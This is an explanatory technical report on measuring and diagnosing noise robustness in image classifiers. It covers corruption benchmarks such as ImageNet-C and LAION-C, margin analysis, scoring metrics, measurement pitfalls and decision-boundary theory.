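# Noise robustness analysis of image classifiers: how to find the causes of wrong predictions

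## What a noise robustness analysis asks, and the terms it uses

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and outputs one label from a fixed list, such as "school bus" or "tabby cat". Pictures from real cameras have random speckle, blur and other damage, and a classifier that labels the clean version of a picture correctly may mislabel the damaged one. Noise robustness analysis is the study of how common these failures are, where they begin, and what would prevent them.

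Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) describe a typical case in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*. Their classifier correctly labels a clean photograph of a sulphur-crested cockatoo. They then add salt-and-pepper noise, which here turns each pixel black or white with a probability of 7 percent. The bird remains plainly visible, but the unchanged classifier now outputs "American egret".

Mistaking one white bird for another is harmless, but image classifiers are also used where errors do harm. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, mention medical images, self-driving cars, and security cameras that must keep classifying threats in fog. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news item that relays the site Electrek, reports that in July 2026 the US road-safety regulator was investigating nine crashes,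 one of them fatal, in which glare, fog or dust had degraded the cameras of Teslas running the company's Full Self-Driving software. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six large general-purpose vision models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of ordinary edit, such as JPEG compression and brightness changes, and found that they were generally not robust.

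The classifier in the cockatoo case is a concept bottleneck model, which outputs a label along with a list of the named concepts behind it. Under noise it still outputs both, and nothing marks either as unreliable. Zhang and colleagues point out that someone who relies on the explanation may act on a wrong decision without noticing.

### Three questions

To measure how often noise causes errors, an analyst needs many pictures, but needs nothing from the classifier except its outputs. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, fell by up to 66 percentage points, depending on the kind and strength of the damage to the pictures.

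One aim of the analysis is to find where the error arises, which may be in a region of the picture, a stage of the network, or both. This requires access to the network's internals. The usual method is a paired protocol, in which the analyst runs the same picture through the same frozen network twice, once clean and once corrupted, and compares the internal numbers. Since nothing else has changed, every difference between the runs comes from the corruption.

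*What would have prevented the error?* Here comparison is no longer enough. The analyst has to change something and run the network again.

People who do this work separate the question of where two runs differ from the question of what would prevent the wrong prediction. The two are easy to confuse because a striking difference looks like an explanation. For *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2020) worked with the winners of a 2017 competition in attacking classifiers to design a tool for comparing runs. One of these experts wanted to know whether two runs separate at a few critical points or drift apart gradually, layer by layer. Another, on finding a neuron that behaved differently, was "interested in the cause of this difference", which might lie in the layer just before or in one much further back. Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction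 about their own results. They followed the corruption through every stage of their classifier, but they state that these measurements are correlational and do not show how much of the lost accuracy each stage causes.

### From pixels to a class

The classifier receives a colour picture as a grid of numbers, three per pixel, for red, green and blue. A neural network turns the grid into a label through a series of layers. In the simplest kind of layer, each neuron multiplies numbers from the layer before by its weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple non-linear rule to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation. Training sets the weights, and a network is frozen when its weights no longer change.

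Stanford CS231n's *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)* works through a small example for pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers. The network is convolutional, meaning that its main layers consist of filters. A filter is a small block of weights, typically 5 by 5 pixels across the three colours, or 75 weights. It slides over the picture, and at each position the network multiplies the weights by the numbers beneath them and adds up the results. The grid of sums is the filter's feature map. Twelve filters produce 12 maps. A rule called ReLU then sets negative activations to zero, a pooling layer shrinks each map to 16 by 16, and a final layer uses the shrunken maps to compute ten scores, one per class.

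Larger networks repeat the filtering step many times. The lecture slides *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025) show that filters in the first layer often respond to edges at a particular angle or to opposing colours, and deeper ones to larger structures such as eyes or letters. Noise enters at the first layer and spreads quickly. If a 5 by 5 filter moves one pixel at a time, it covers any pixel that isn't near the border at 25 positions. If the first layer has 12 feature maps, turning one such pixel white can therefore change 25 activations in each map, or 300 in total.

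According to Li and colleagues, convolutional networks dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020, and transformers have since taken over. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts the picture into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Its layers apply attention, an operation that updates each patch's list with a weighted mixture of the lists of all patches. Information can therefore cross the whole picture in one layer, whereas a convolutional filter covers only a small window. The network computes the class scores from the final state of one extra list, the class token, which belongs to no patch. Salt-and-pepper noise at the cockatoo setting hits about 18 of the 256 pixels in a 16-by-16 patch, so practically every patch is damaged when it enters the network.

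The cockatoo classifier contains a vision transformer of this kind, taken from CLIP, an OpenAI system described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be treated as a direction in space. Training moves an image's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. To classify an image, the user supplies a phrase for each class, such as "A photo of a cockatoo". CLIP scores each class by multiplying the cosine similarity of the image and phrase embeddings (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles) by a scale factor learned in training. Many other systems keep only the image encoder and feed its embedding into their own layers, as Zhang and colleagues do.

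All these designs end with one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. This never changes their order, so the predicted class is the one with the highest logit.

### The margin

How close was the classifier to an error? A label alone cannot tell, and the probability of the winning class gives only part of the answer. The margin does better. It compares the true class with its strongest rival:

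margin = logit of the true class − highest logit among the other classes

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the classifier gives the clean cockatoo picture a logit of 9.0 for "cockatoo" and 6.5 for the runner-up, "American egret". The margin is 2.5. With noise, the two logits become 6.0 and 6.8, and the margin is −0.8. The margin is negative exactly when some other class outscores the true one, which makes the prediction wrong. (An exact tie gives a margin of zero, which *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) counts as an error.) To explain why noise made a correct prediction wrong, we therefore need to explain why the margin fell from positive to negative. Pictures whose margin was already negative when clean need a separate count, since noise did not cause those errors.

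The margin also shows damage that an error count misses. A picture whose margin drops from 2.5 to 0.1 still gets the right label. A drop in the margin can be split into the changes in the two classes' scores. In the example, the margin fell by 3.3, of which 3.0 came from a lower cockatoo score and 0.3 from a higher egret score, so one would first look for cockatoo features that the network no longer detects. But if the noise had lowered all 1,000 logits by 3.0, the fall in the cockatoo score would not have affected the prediction, so an analyst should check how the other classes' scores changed before concluding much from it.

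The size of a margin is meaningful only within one network, although its sign means the same thing in every network. Multiplying every logit by ten makes the margin ten times larger without changing any prediction, and CLIP's learned scale factor multiplies logits in this way.

### Noise, corruption and adversarial perturbation

Noise, in the strict sense, is random disturbance of pixel values. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) give causes for three common types in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Gaussian noise can appear in low light, shot noise exists because light arrives in discrete units, and impulse noise, the colour counterpart of salt-and-pepper noise, can come from bit errors.

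Corruption is a broader term than noise and covers any degradation not intended as an attack, including blur, fog and heavy compression. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) sorts corruptions by whether they arise in the environment, the sensor and optics, image processing or image transfer. Researchers usually apply corruptions artificially to clean images at graded severities. The cockatoo's noise was severity 3 of 5.

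An adversarial perturbation is a small change that someone computes to make a particular classifier fail. Random noise pushes the pixels in no particular direction, and most of its effect may be irrelevant to the margin. An attacker searches for the direction in which the margin falls fastest, so even a change too faint to see can cause an error. Hendrycks and Dietterich define the two kinds of robustness separately. Corruption robustness is the classifier's average accuracy over a set of corruptions, ideally weighted by how often each occurs in the world. Adversarial robustness is the lowest accuracy that any added change within a small size limit can produce. A classifier that scores well on one may still score poorly on the other.

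A remedy for one kind of damage can fail on another. When Gao and colleagues trained a vision transformer further on blurred pictures, its accuracy on new blurred pictures rose from 64.9 percent to as much as 75.3 percent, but its accuracy on noisy pictures barely changed. Further training on noise likewise helped with noise but barely helped with blur. A remedy for some kinds of damage can also lower accuracy on others. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) reports earlier work in which training on adversarial perturbations made a classifier more robust to noise and to many blurs, but reduced its accuracy under the most severe change of contrast from 85.66 to 55.29 percent. If all these errors had one common cause, a remedy that removed it should have helped with all of them.

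Similar appearance is not a reliable guide either. Becker and colleagues point out that an out-of-focus lens, a moving camera and smoothing software can all produce what looks like the same blur. These blurs vary across the image in different ways, and a classifier that copes with the standard artificial blur may still fail on the others. A diagnosis should therefore name the corruption and severity for which it was established.

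Authors use the words "noise" and "adversarial" differently. The "noise" in the title of the paper by Cao and colleagues is adversarial. Their main example is a panda picture that an attacker has altered so that the network labels it a monkey. Gao and colleagues call their training "adversarial", although it uses ordinary blur and Gaussian noise, not changes aimed at the network. A reader has to check how the pictures in a study were altered before applying its findings to a noisy camera.

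"Label noise" means wrong labels in the training data, such as a clean photo of a cockatoo labeled "egret". The network learns from these false examples during training, and the remedies are cleaner data or training methods that tolerate mistakes. This report covers a different problem, in which the label is right, the weights are fixed, and the image is damaged.

### Attribution and intervention

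An attribution divides a score among the parts that went into it. At the last layer of the cockatoo classifier, the logit of a class is a constant plus the sum of each concept's activation times its weight, so Zhang and colleagues can take that product as the concept's contribution. Attribution to pixels is harder because many layers of non-linear steps separate a pixel from a logit. There is no single correct way to divide a score across those layers, and different methods use different rules.

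An intervention changes an activation, a weight or part of the picture to test whether the prediction changes. At the last layer, setting one activation to zero removes exactly its contribution from the logit. At earlier layers, the effect of removing an activation can differ from its contribution, because changing one activation alters many others downstream.

A car that started yesterday won't start this morning, and its windscreen now has frost on it. Scraping off the frost doesn't help, but the car starts when the owner attaches jump leads. The cold night produced the frost and also weakened the battery. The frost was therefore a difference between the two mornings, and even a reliable sign of trouble, but it didn't cause the failure. The jump leads show only that more current was enough to start the car, and a night in a heated garage might have worked as well.

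Noise on a photograph changes thousands of activations at once, and many of those changes may not contribute to the wrong prediction. A paired comparison lists all the changes, and an attribution can rank them by how much they contribute to the wrong class's score. To test whether one of them mattered, an analyst can restore that activation's clean value in the noisy run and check whether the margin becomes positive again. Becker and colleagues use "causal" in a different sense. They call their taxonomy causal because it records where in the imaging process a degradation came from, and they state that they do not mean the effect of an intervention. Knowing that bit errors put the white specks on the cockatoo picture would not explain why those specks made the network output "American egret".

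## Measuring how a classifier fails as noise increases

Before looking for the cause of an error, an analyst needs to know how many errors noise produces, at what severity they begin, and which images they affect. Measuring this takes five steps: choose kinds of noise that match the deployment, set their severities, corrupt a set of labelled images, run the paired protocol, and score the results.

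### Choosing the noise and its strength

The right noise to test with depends on the camera. Besides low light and bit errors, *ConwayNet* (Cohen and Gilmore, 2026) lists the amplifier as a source of Gaussian noise and dead pixels as a source of impulse noise. To find out whether Gaussian or shot noise dominates, an analyst can photograph a still scene many times under steady light and measure how much each pixel varies. Gaussian noise is equally strong in dark and bright areas, whereas shot noise grows with brightness.

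Each formula applies to one colour value at a time. Let x be the clean value, on a scale from 0 (none of that colour) to 1 (full intensity), and let y be the noisy value.

- Gaussian noise: y = x + σz, where z is a random draw from the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
- Shot noise: y = k / λ, where k is a random whole number from the Poisson distribution with mean λx.
- Impulse noise: y = 0 with probability p/2, y = 1 with probability p/2, and y = x otherwise.

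In the shot noise formula, k is the number of photons counted and λ is the average count at full intensity. A smaller λ means less light and more noise. The standard deviation of y is √(x/λ), so pure black pixels (x = 0) never change.

An ordinary image file holds only 256 levels per colour, so two more operations follow. Clipping replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1, and rounding moves the result to the nearest level:

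stored value = round(255 × min(1, max(0, y))) / 255

The standard test of this kind is ImageNet-C, a corrupted copy of ImageNet's validation images that Hendrycks and Dietterich published. Its code uses these settings:

| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, σ | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Shot, λ | 60 | 25 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| Impulse, p | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.27 |

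The noise in the last column is severe. With λ = 3, a mid-grey value of 0.5 corresponds to 1.5 photons on average, and by the Poisson formula it becomes 0 in 22 percent of cases and 1 in 19 percent. Impulse noise affects red, green and blue values separately, so its specks are coloured. At p = 0.09, it replaces at least one of the three values in about a quarter of all pixels.

The same severity number can stand for different noise settings. Severity 3 corrupted 7 percent of whole pixels in the cockatoo picture, but in ImageNet-C it corrupts 9 percent of colour values. A study should therefore report the setting itself (σ, λ or p).

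Because of clipping, strong Gaussian noise also reduces contrast. The noise averages zero, but on a pure white area clipping removes the upward half. With σ = 0.38, the area darkens by 0.15 on average (σ/√(2π)), and a pure black area brightens by the same amount. Some of the resulting errors may come from the lower contrast. Testing the classifier on clean images with their contrast lowered by the same amount would show how many.

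### Noise, resizing and normalisation

Most classifiers need images of a fixed size with normalised values. A common normalisation for ImageNet subtracts 0.485 from each red value and divides the result by 0.229, with similar numbers for green and blue. Cohen and Gilmore scale each image to the range from 0 to 1, add the noise, clip, round to 8 bits, and normalise last. They also give every network in a comparison the same corrupted images.

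Adding noise after normalisation instead of before it makes the noise weaker. With σ = 0.08, the noise in the original units of the red channel is only 0.08 × 0.229, or 0.018, which is less than a quarter of severity 1. If the program then clips values to the range from 0 to 1, it also erases all detail in areas darker than average.

Resizing a noisy image matters as much, because it changes the noise. Shrinking an image from 448 to 224 pixels a side by averaging blocks of four pixels halves the standard deviation of independent noise. This reduces the standard deviation of severity 5 Gaussian noise from 0.38 to about 0.19, which is close to severity 3. Enlarging a noisy image spreads each speck over several pixels, which makes the grain coarser. A real sensor adds noise before any resizing, so a test meant to imitate a camera should also add noise first.

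*CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) mentions that researchers have used slightly different pipelines for ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the benchmark's images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so every "Gaussian noise" image also has slight compression damage. A difference of a point or two between scores in different papers may therefore come from file handling.

### Lost and gained answers

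In a hypothetical test, a classifier correctly labels 800 of 1,000 clean images. When noise is added, it mislabels 260 of those 800 but correctly labels 20 of the 200 it had previously mislabelled. It now labels 800 − 260 + 20 = 560 images correctly, so accuracy falls from 80 to 56 percent. The net loss is 240 correct labels, although 280 images changed between right and wrong.

With added noise, the classifier lost 260 images, or 32.5 percent of those it had classified correctly, and gained 20, or 10 percent of those it had gotten wrong. These two rates describe the result better than the 24-point fall in accuracy does. The search for causes should start from the 260 lost images rather than the 180 that were wrong both times. The classifier was probably already close to the right answer on the 20 gained images.

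The paired protocol also makes the estimate more precise. In this example, the 95 percent confidence interval for the drop in accuracy is about 24 ± 3 percentage points, compared with about 24 ± 4 if the clean and noisy images had been two unrelated sets of 1,000.

Without labels, an analyst can still count how often the prediction changes. Hendrycks and Dietterich call this the flip probability and measure it on a companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, whose sequences of more than 30 frames change an image very slightly. For noise, the flip probability is the share of noisy frames whose prediction differs from that of the clean image. For gradual changes, such as a slow zoom, it compares neighbouring frames. ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, changed its prediction in 15.6 percent of these comparisons. In the invented test, at least 280 images flip, and more if some of the 180 moved from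 one wrong label to another.

Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, made the same split on a large scale. A vision-language model takes a picture and a written question about it, and answers in words. The researchers gave 13 such models 849 multiple-choice questions, first with clean pictures and then with 19 kinds of corruption at five severities, keeping the questions and answer options the same.

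| Clean picture → corrupted picture | Invented test | Sui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 54% | 39.91% |
| Right → wrong | 26% | 12.04% |
| Wrong → right | 2% | 4.82% |
| Wrong → wrong | 18% | 43.23% |

Accuracy fell by only about 7 points, while nearly 17 percent of the answers switched between right and wrong. Sui and colleagues had picked the 849 questions from a pool of 4,000, partly because small models changed their answers to them under corruption, so these are not natural failure rates. The split between originally right and originally wrong answers is more informative than the total number of changes. As severity rose, the damage to originally right answers grew, most of all under blur, but originally wrong answers improved somewhat. Sui and colleagues attribute this improvement to instability rather than robustness, because a corruption that makes answers unstable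 will push some wrong ones onto the right option.

They also computed a gap for each answer, |c − q|, where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the probability of the chosen option. Among answers that stayed right, the gap widened by 0.019 on average, which means the right option lost about two percentage points of probability. The remaining probability was also spread more evenly. This is evidence that the probability of an answer can fall before the answer changes.

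The average erosion is small, though, and it covers every answer that stayed right, so it does not show that the answers that lost the most support were the next to fail. The gap widened by 0.679 among answers that went from right to wrong, but most of that increase follows from how the gap is defined. If a model goes from being 80 percent sure of the right option to being 80 percent sure of a wrong one, its gap rises from 0.2 to 0.8 even though its confidence hasn't changed.

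Models can also rank differently on accuracy and support. Falcon2 lost the least accuracy of the 13 models (4.0 points), but mPLUG-Owl3 came first on a score that combines the gap with the spread of the probabilities. Qwen2.5-VL had the highest clean accuracy, 66.7 percent, and lost the most, 11.5 points.

For an image classifier, an analyst can plot each image's margin against noise severity to find where the margin reaches zero. Sabour, Khasahmadi and Zhao found in *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* (2026) that representation drift grows with severity.

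### ImageNet-C and its two scores

ImageNet-C contains 15 corruptions in four groups: noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness changes) and digital (contrast changes, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each corruption has five severities, giving 75 corrupted versions of the validation set. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these 15 corruptions and supply four others, including speckle noise, for use during development.

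Some corruptions are harder than others, so an average of raw error rates would mix unlike quantities. The benchmark instead divides a classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. Write E(s,c) for the classifier's error rate at severity s of corruption c, and A(s,c) for AlexNet's. The corruption error is

CE(c) = [E(1,c) + … + E(5,c)] / [A(1,c) + … + A(5,c)]

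usually multiplied by 100. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

Corruption errors are measured relative to AlexNet's errors, so an mCE is not a percentage of wrong answers. *VITA* (2022) lists AlexNet's average errors as 88.6 percent for Gaussian noise, 92.3 percent for impulse noise and 82.0 percent for defocus blur. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network from 2015, has a corruption error of 80 for Gaussian noise, so it mislabels about 71 percent of those images (0.80 × 88.6).

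The division also gives more weight to corruptions that AlexNet handled better, whether or not they are more important. One extra percentage point of error adds 1.22 points to the corruption error for defocus blur, but only 1.08 for impulse noise, because AlexNet did worse on impulse noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline would do, even one that is always wrong, which would make the mCE a plain average error. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* reports that plain average next to the mCE, which lets readers see whether the weights affect a comparison.

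A classifier can earn a low mCE simply by being more accurate on everything. The relative corruption error removes that advantage by subtracting the error on clean images:

Relative CE(c) = {[E(1,c) − E(clean)] + … + [E(5,c) − E(clean)]} / {[A(1,c) − A(clean)] + … + [A(5,c) − A(clean)]}

Gaussian noise raises AlexNet's error from 43.5 percent on clean images to 88.6 percent, an increase of 45.1 points. It raises ResNet-50's error from 23.9 percent to about 71 percent, an increase of about 47 points. ResNet-50 still makes fewer errors than AlexNet on the noisy images, but its error rises slightly more. Across all 15 corruptions, ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7 and a relative mCE of 105.0. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded from such figures that robustness in itself had barely changed between AlexNet and ResNet.

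A classifier with a higher clean error can still do better on corrupted images. DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, has a clean error of 25.6 percent, slightly higher than ResNet-50's, but its mCE (73.4) and relative mCE (92.8) are both lower. A program that guessed at random would have a relative mCE of zero, which looks like perfect robustness, so the relative score is only useful alongside the clean error.

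### Where leading models stand

Scores have fallen a long way since 2019. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports an mCE of 53.6 for ConvNeXt-base, a modern convolutional network with an up-to-date training recipe. Large models trained on far more images have the lowest scores. *DINOv3* (2025) introduces a vision transformer with seven billion parameters that learned from images without labels. Its developers froze this network and its rivals, then trained a single linear layer on ImageNet for each one to produce class scores.

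| Model | Accuracy on clean ImageNet | mCE | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 100.0 | Hendrycks and Dietterich |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 76.7 | Hendrycks and Dietterich |
| ConvNeXt-base | 84.0% | 53.6 | Yang and colleagues |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 30.0 | *DINOv3* |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 24.1 | *DINOv3* |
| PEcore | 89.3% | 22.7 | *DINOv3* |
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 19.6 | *DINOv3* |

DINOv3 makes roughly one-fifth as many errors as AlexNet. SigLIP 2 is slightly more accurate on clean images but has an mCE ten points higher, so clean accuracy no longer predicts the ranking among the top models. The last four rows are not strictly comparable with the first three because the DINOv3 evaluation used images resized to 448 or 512 pixels a side, while the standard ImageNet-C files are 224 pixels wide. If the images were resized from those files, the noise was enlarged too.

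Some models trained on web images do worse. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that an unmodified CLIP classifier correctly labels 55.0 percent of ImageNet-C images with changed brightness, but 13.0 percent with Gaussian noise and 13.7 percent with impulse noise.

Researchers have added benchmarks with other corruptions. ImageNet-C̄ ("C-bar") has ten, including blue and brownish noise, whose strength differs between coarse and fine grain. ImageNet-3DCC has twelve, including bit errors. *Later Is Better* (2026) tested two small vision transformers, sped up by merging or dropping patches, on both benchmarks at severity 5. Their accuracy on ImageNet-3DCC averaged about 42 percent, but fell to 15.5 and 16.7 percent under bit errors.

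Noise may no longer be the main problem for vision-language models. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) ranks corruptions by the harm they do. For Google's Gemma3-12B, the worst five include blur, resampling and elastic stretching, but no kind of pixel noise at any severity. Glass blur at low severity did almost as much damage as the worst corruption at high severity (8.9 against 9.9), so the same severity label does not indicate equal harm across corruptions.

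### Whether the corruptions are still unfamiliar

ImageNet consists mostly of clean photographs, so in 2019 ImageNet-C tested networks trained on it with corruptions that were largely new to them. Image collections scraped from the web contain many grainy, blurred and compressed pictures. If a model trained on such a collection does well on ImageNet-C, it may be robust to unfamiliar corruptions, or its training data may have included similar ones.

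In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that most ImageNet-C corruptions are no longer new to the many models trained on LAION, a public collection of web images and captions. They searched LAION for the names of the corruptions and easily found similar pictures. They also computed the Fréchet inception distance, which compares two sets of images by the average and spread of their features in a network. The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for their new benchmark, LAION-C.

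LAION-C uses six artificial distortions that rarely occur on the web. One rebuilds the image as a mosaic of small pictures, and another covers it with stickers. The others cut it into bent vertical lines, shift strips of it sideways, lay geometric shapes over it, or brighten and darken it in a checkerboard pattern. Each distortion has five intensities, from nearly harmless to a level at which either people or a mid-sized vision transformer can only guess. The benchmark has 16 broad classes, such as "bird" and "boat", so that people can take the test too.

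Images that nobody could classify can't be used to measure robustness, so Li and colleagues checked that the distorted images still contained enough information to classify. They fine-tuned a large vision transformer on the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51.2 to 93.6 percent on vertical lines and from 24.6 to 67.4 percent on stickers, which shows that the images contained information the original model had failed to use.

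Li and colleagues then compared 58 vision models with 19 people in a laboratory. The models' average accuracy stayed near or above 60 percent on ImageNet-C, also reduced to 16 classes, even at high severity, but was much lower and varied more between models on LAION-C. Still, the best models matched or beat the best people on most distortions, and people were clearly ahead only on the strongest vertical lines. This is evidence that web-trained models have not merely memorised familiar distortions. Li and colleagues conclude that the best models have become better at handling unexpected input.

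So exposure to noisy pictures in training probably explains part of the progress on ImageNet-C, but these results don't show how much. Finding such pictures in LAION doesn't establish how common they are or what a model learned from them. Li and colleagues did not run a direct test, which would train the same model with and without those pictures. The size of the effect matters to anyone who relies on a low mCE to mean that a classifier will handle untested kinds of damage. It matters less to someone with a particular camera, who needs to know how the classifier does on that camera's noise, whether or not the model saw similar noise in training.

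### Errors of measurement

ImageNet-C is a fixed set of files, with one random draw of noise per image for each kind and severity of noise. One draw is enough to estimate overall accuracy, but not to list failures reliably. Suppose that 520 images each have an even chance of being mislabelled under some noise, and the rest are always labelled correctly. Two draws would each produce about 260 errors, but only about 130 images would be mislabelled in both. If the total is stable but the list changes between draws, more draws are needed. *SwordBench* (2026) repeats its tests on Gaussian and shot noise with five random seeds. An analyst who wants to explain individual errors should record how often each image fails over many draws and start with those that nearly always fail.

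At very high severity, accuracy approaches chance (0.1 percent for 1,000 classes, 6.25 percent for 16), so all classifiers look equally bad and further noise makes no difference. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) follows earlier work in reporting ImageNet-C results only at severity 5, while *SwordBench* omits severity 5 because the corruption often hides the object. *SwordBench* finds that CLIP's accuracy visibly drops from severity 3 for Gaussian noise and from severity 4 for shot noise. Reporting the whole curve of accuracy against severity is better, because a single score at severity 5 cannot show where a drop like this begins.

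A flat curve can also make a model look more robust than it is. *PoseBench* (2026), which tests whether vision models register the orientation of objects, found that DeiT III's score barely changed as more of the object was hidden, staying between 0.53 and 0.57 at every level. *PoseBench* calls this a floor effect rather than robustness. The score was already low when the object was fully visible, so it had little room to fall.

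Averaging accuracy over different kinds of corruption hides failures and can even make a method that lowers accuracy under noise appear to help. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* reports results for TDA, a method that adjusts CLIP while it is in use. TDA raised CLIP's average accuracy on ImageNet-C from 25.7 to 25.8 percent but lowered its accuracy under Gaussian noise from 13.0 to 9.6 percent. *Position Aware Layer Queries for Test Time Training in Vision Language Models* (2026) gives a similar case at severity 3. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, averages 62.5 percent and a competing method, TTT-MAE, averages 64.4, but OpenCLIP is 5 points ahead on fog and 8 points behind on glass blur. A wide spread around the average is a sign of this problem, and reporting accuracy for each corruption separately avoids it.

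Noise in the training data can also distort a score. In *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026), adding Gaussian noise to an existing training method, AugMix, cut the average error on corrupted images from 62.4 to 60.8 percent. Part of such a gain may come from training on noise similar to the test noise. This effect shows up when the classifier is tested on corruptions unlike those in its training. When Yang and colleagues added their method to AugMix, the mCE on ImageNet-C fell from 72.8 to 68.1, but on ImageNet-C̄ it rose slightly, from 74.8 to 75.4.

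## Finding which properties of the noise and the image cause errors

Once an analyst knows which images the classifier gets wrong, the next step is to find which properties of the noise or the images cause the errors. Much of this work needs no access to the network's internals. The analyst changes the noise in a controlled way, for instance by confining it to fine detail or to the background, and records how the predicted labels change.

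### Distance to the decision boundary

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, or one point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. The decision boundary is the set of points where the margin is zero. A picture's distance from the boundary is the length of the smallest change that takes it there. The length, or norm, of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values.

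For a linear classifier with two classes, this distance to the boundary, D, determines how often Gaussian noise causes an error. The classifier's margin is w·x + b, where x is the picture, w holds one weight per colour value, w·x is the sum of each weight times its colour value, and b is a constant. Let m be the margin of the clean picture and ‖w‖ the length of w.

1. The margin changes fastest along w, by ‖w‖ per unit of length, so D = m/‖w‖.
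2. Gaussian noise adds σz to the picture, where z holds an independent standard normal draw for every value. The margin changes by σ(w·z). A sum of independent normal draws is itself normal, and this one has mean 0 and standard deviation σ‖w‖.
3. The label becomes wrong when that change is below −m. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal draw is below t. Then

error probability = Φ(−m / (σ‖w‖)) = Φ(−D/σ)

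When D = 0.5, noise causes errors in fewer than one in a million noisy copies at σ = 0.1, in 2.3 percent (Φ(−2)) at σ = 0.25, and in 15.9 percent (Φ(−1)) at σ = 0.5. This steep rise is one reason a picture may keep its label through several severities and then begin to be misclassified.

A single flat boundary cannot produce an error rate above 50 percent, because half of all noise patterns push the image away from it. So if an image is misclassified in nearly every noise draw, there must be another explanation: several other classes may be close by, the boundary may curve around the image, or clipping may have lowered the contrast of the whole image.

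Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used the formula in reverse, to estimate the distance from the error rate:

D = −σ Φ⁻¹(error rate)

If 1 percent of noisy copies fail at σ = 0.1, the boundary is 0.23 away from the clean picture. For a small picture of 3,072 values, the noise has a typical length of 0.1 × √3072, or 5.54. The nearest error is therefore more than 20 times closer to the clean picture than a typical noisy copy.

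Neural networks aren't linear, so Ford and colleagues checked how well the formula fits them. They used pictures from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes. For each picture, they found the σ at which the classifier got 1 percent of noisy copies wrong, then used an adversarial attack to search for the nearest error. For most pictures, the distance to that error was close to the linear prediction. In one example, the classifier labeled 0.1 percent of the copies of a panda picture "miniature poodle" when the noise had σ = 0.08. The formula predicts a distance of 0.25 to the poodle boundary, and the attack found an error with that label at 0.19. But an attack that could target any class found an error at 0.024, so an estimate based on one wrong label can miss a much closer error with another label.

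The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies to every classifier, however curved its boundary. It implies that if the error rate under noise, μ, is below one half, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A small further change would therefore make the classifier mislabel many of the noisy pictures it still labels correctly.

### Why random noise must be larger than an attack

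In a space of d dimensions, only about 1/√d of the length of random noise typically lies along the direct line to the boundary, while an attack can lie entirely along it. Random noise must therefore be about √d times as long as the smallest successful attack. For a 224-by-224 colour picture, d is 150,528 and √d is about 388. If the boundary is 0.5 away, the noise must have a length of about 194, which corresponds to σ = 0.5 and, by the formula above, an error rate of 15.9 percent.

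Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the same factor holds for non-linear classifiers under certain assumptions. The noise must have no preferred direction, and the boundary between the picture's class and each nearby class must be smooth and almost flat. They measure flatness by the radius of the largest ball that touches the boundary without crossing it. For fully random noise, their theorem requires this radius to be at least 5d times the distance to the boundary, or about 750,000 times for a 224-by-224 picture. The √d rule may still hold when the boundary is less flat than this. Even when all the assumptions are met, the theorem gives only loose bounds on the factor for a single random direction.

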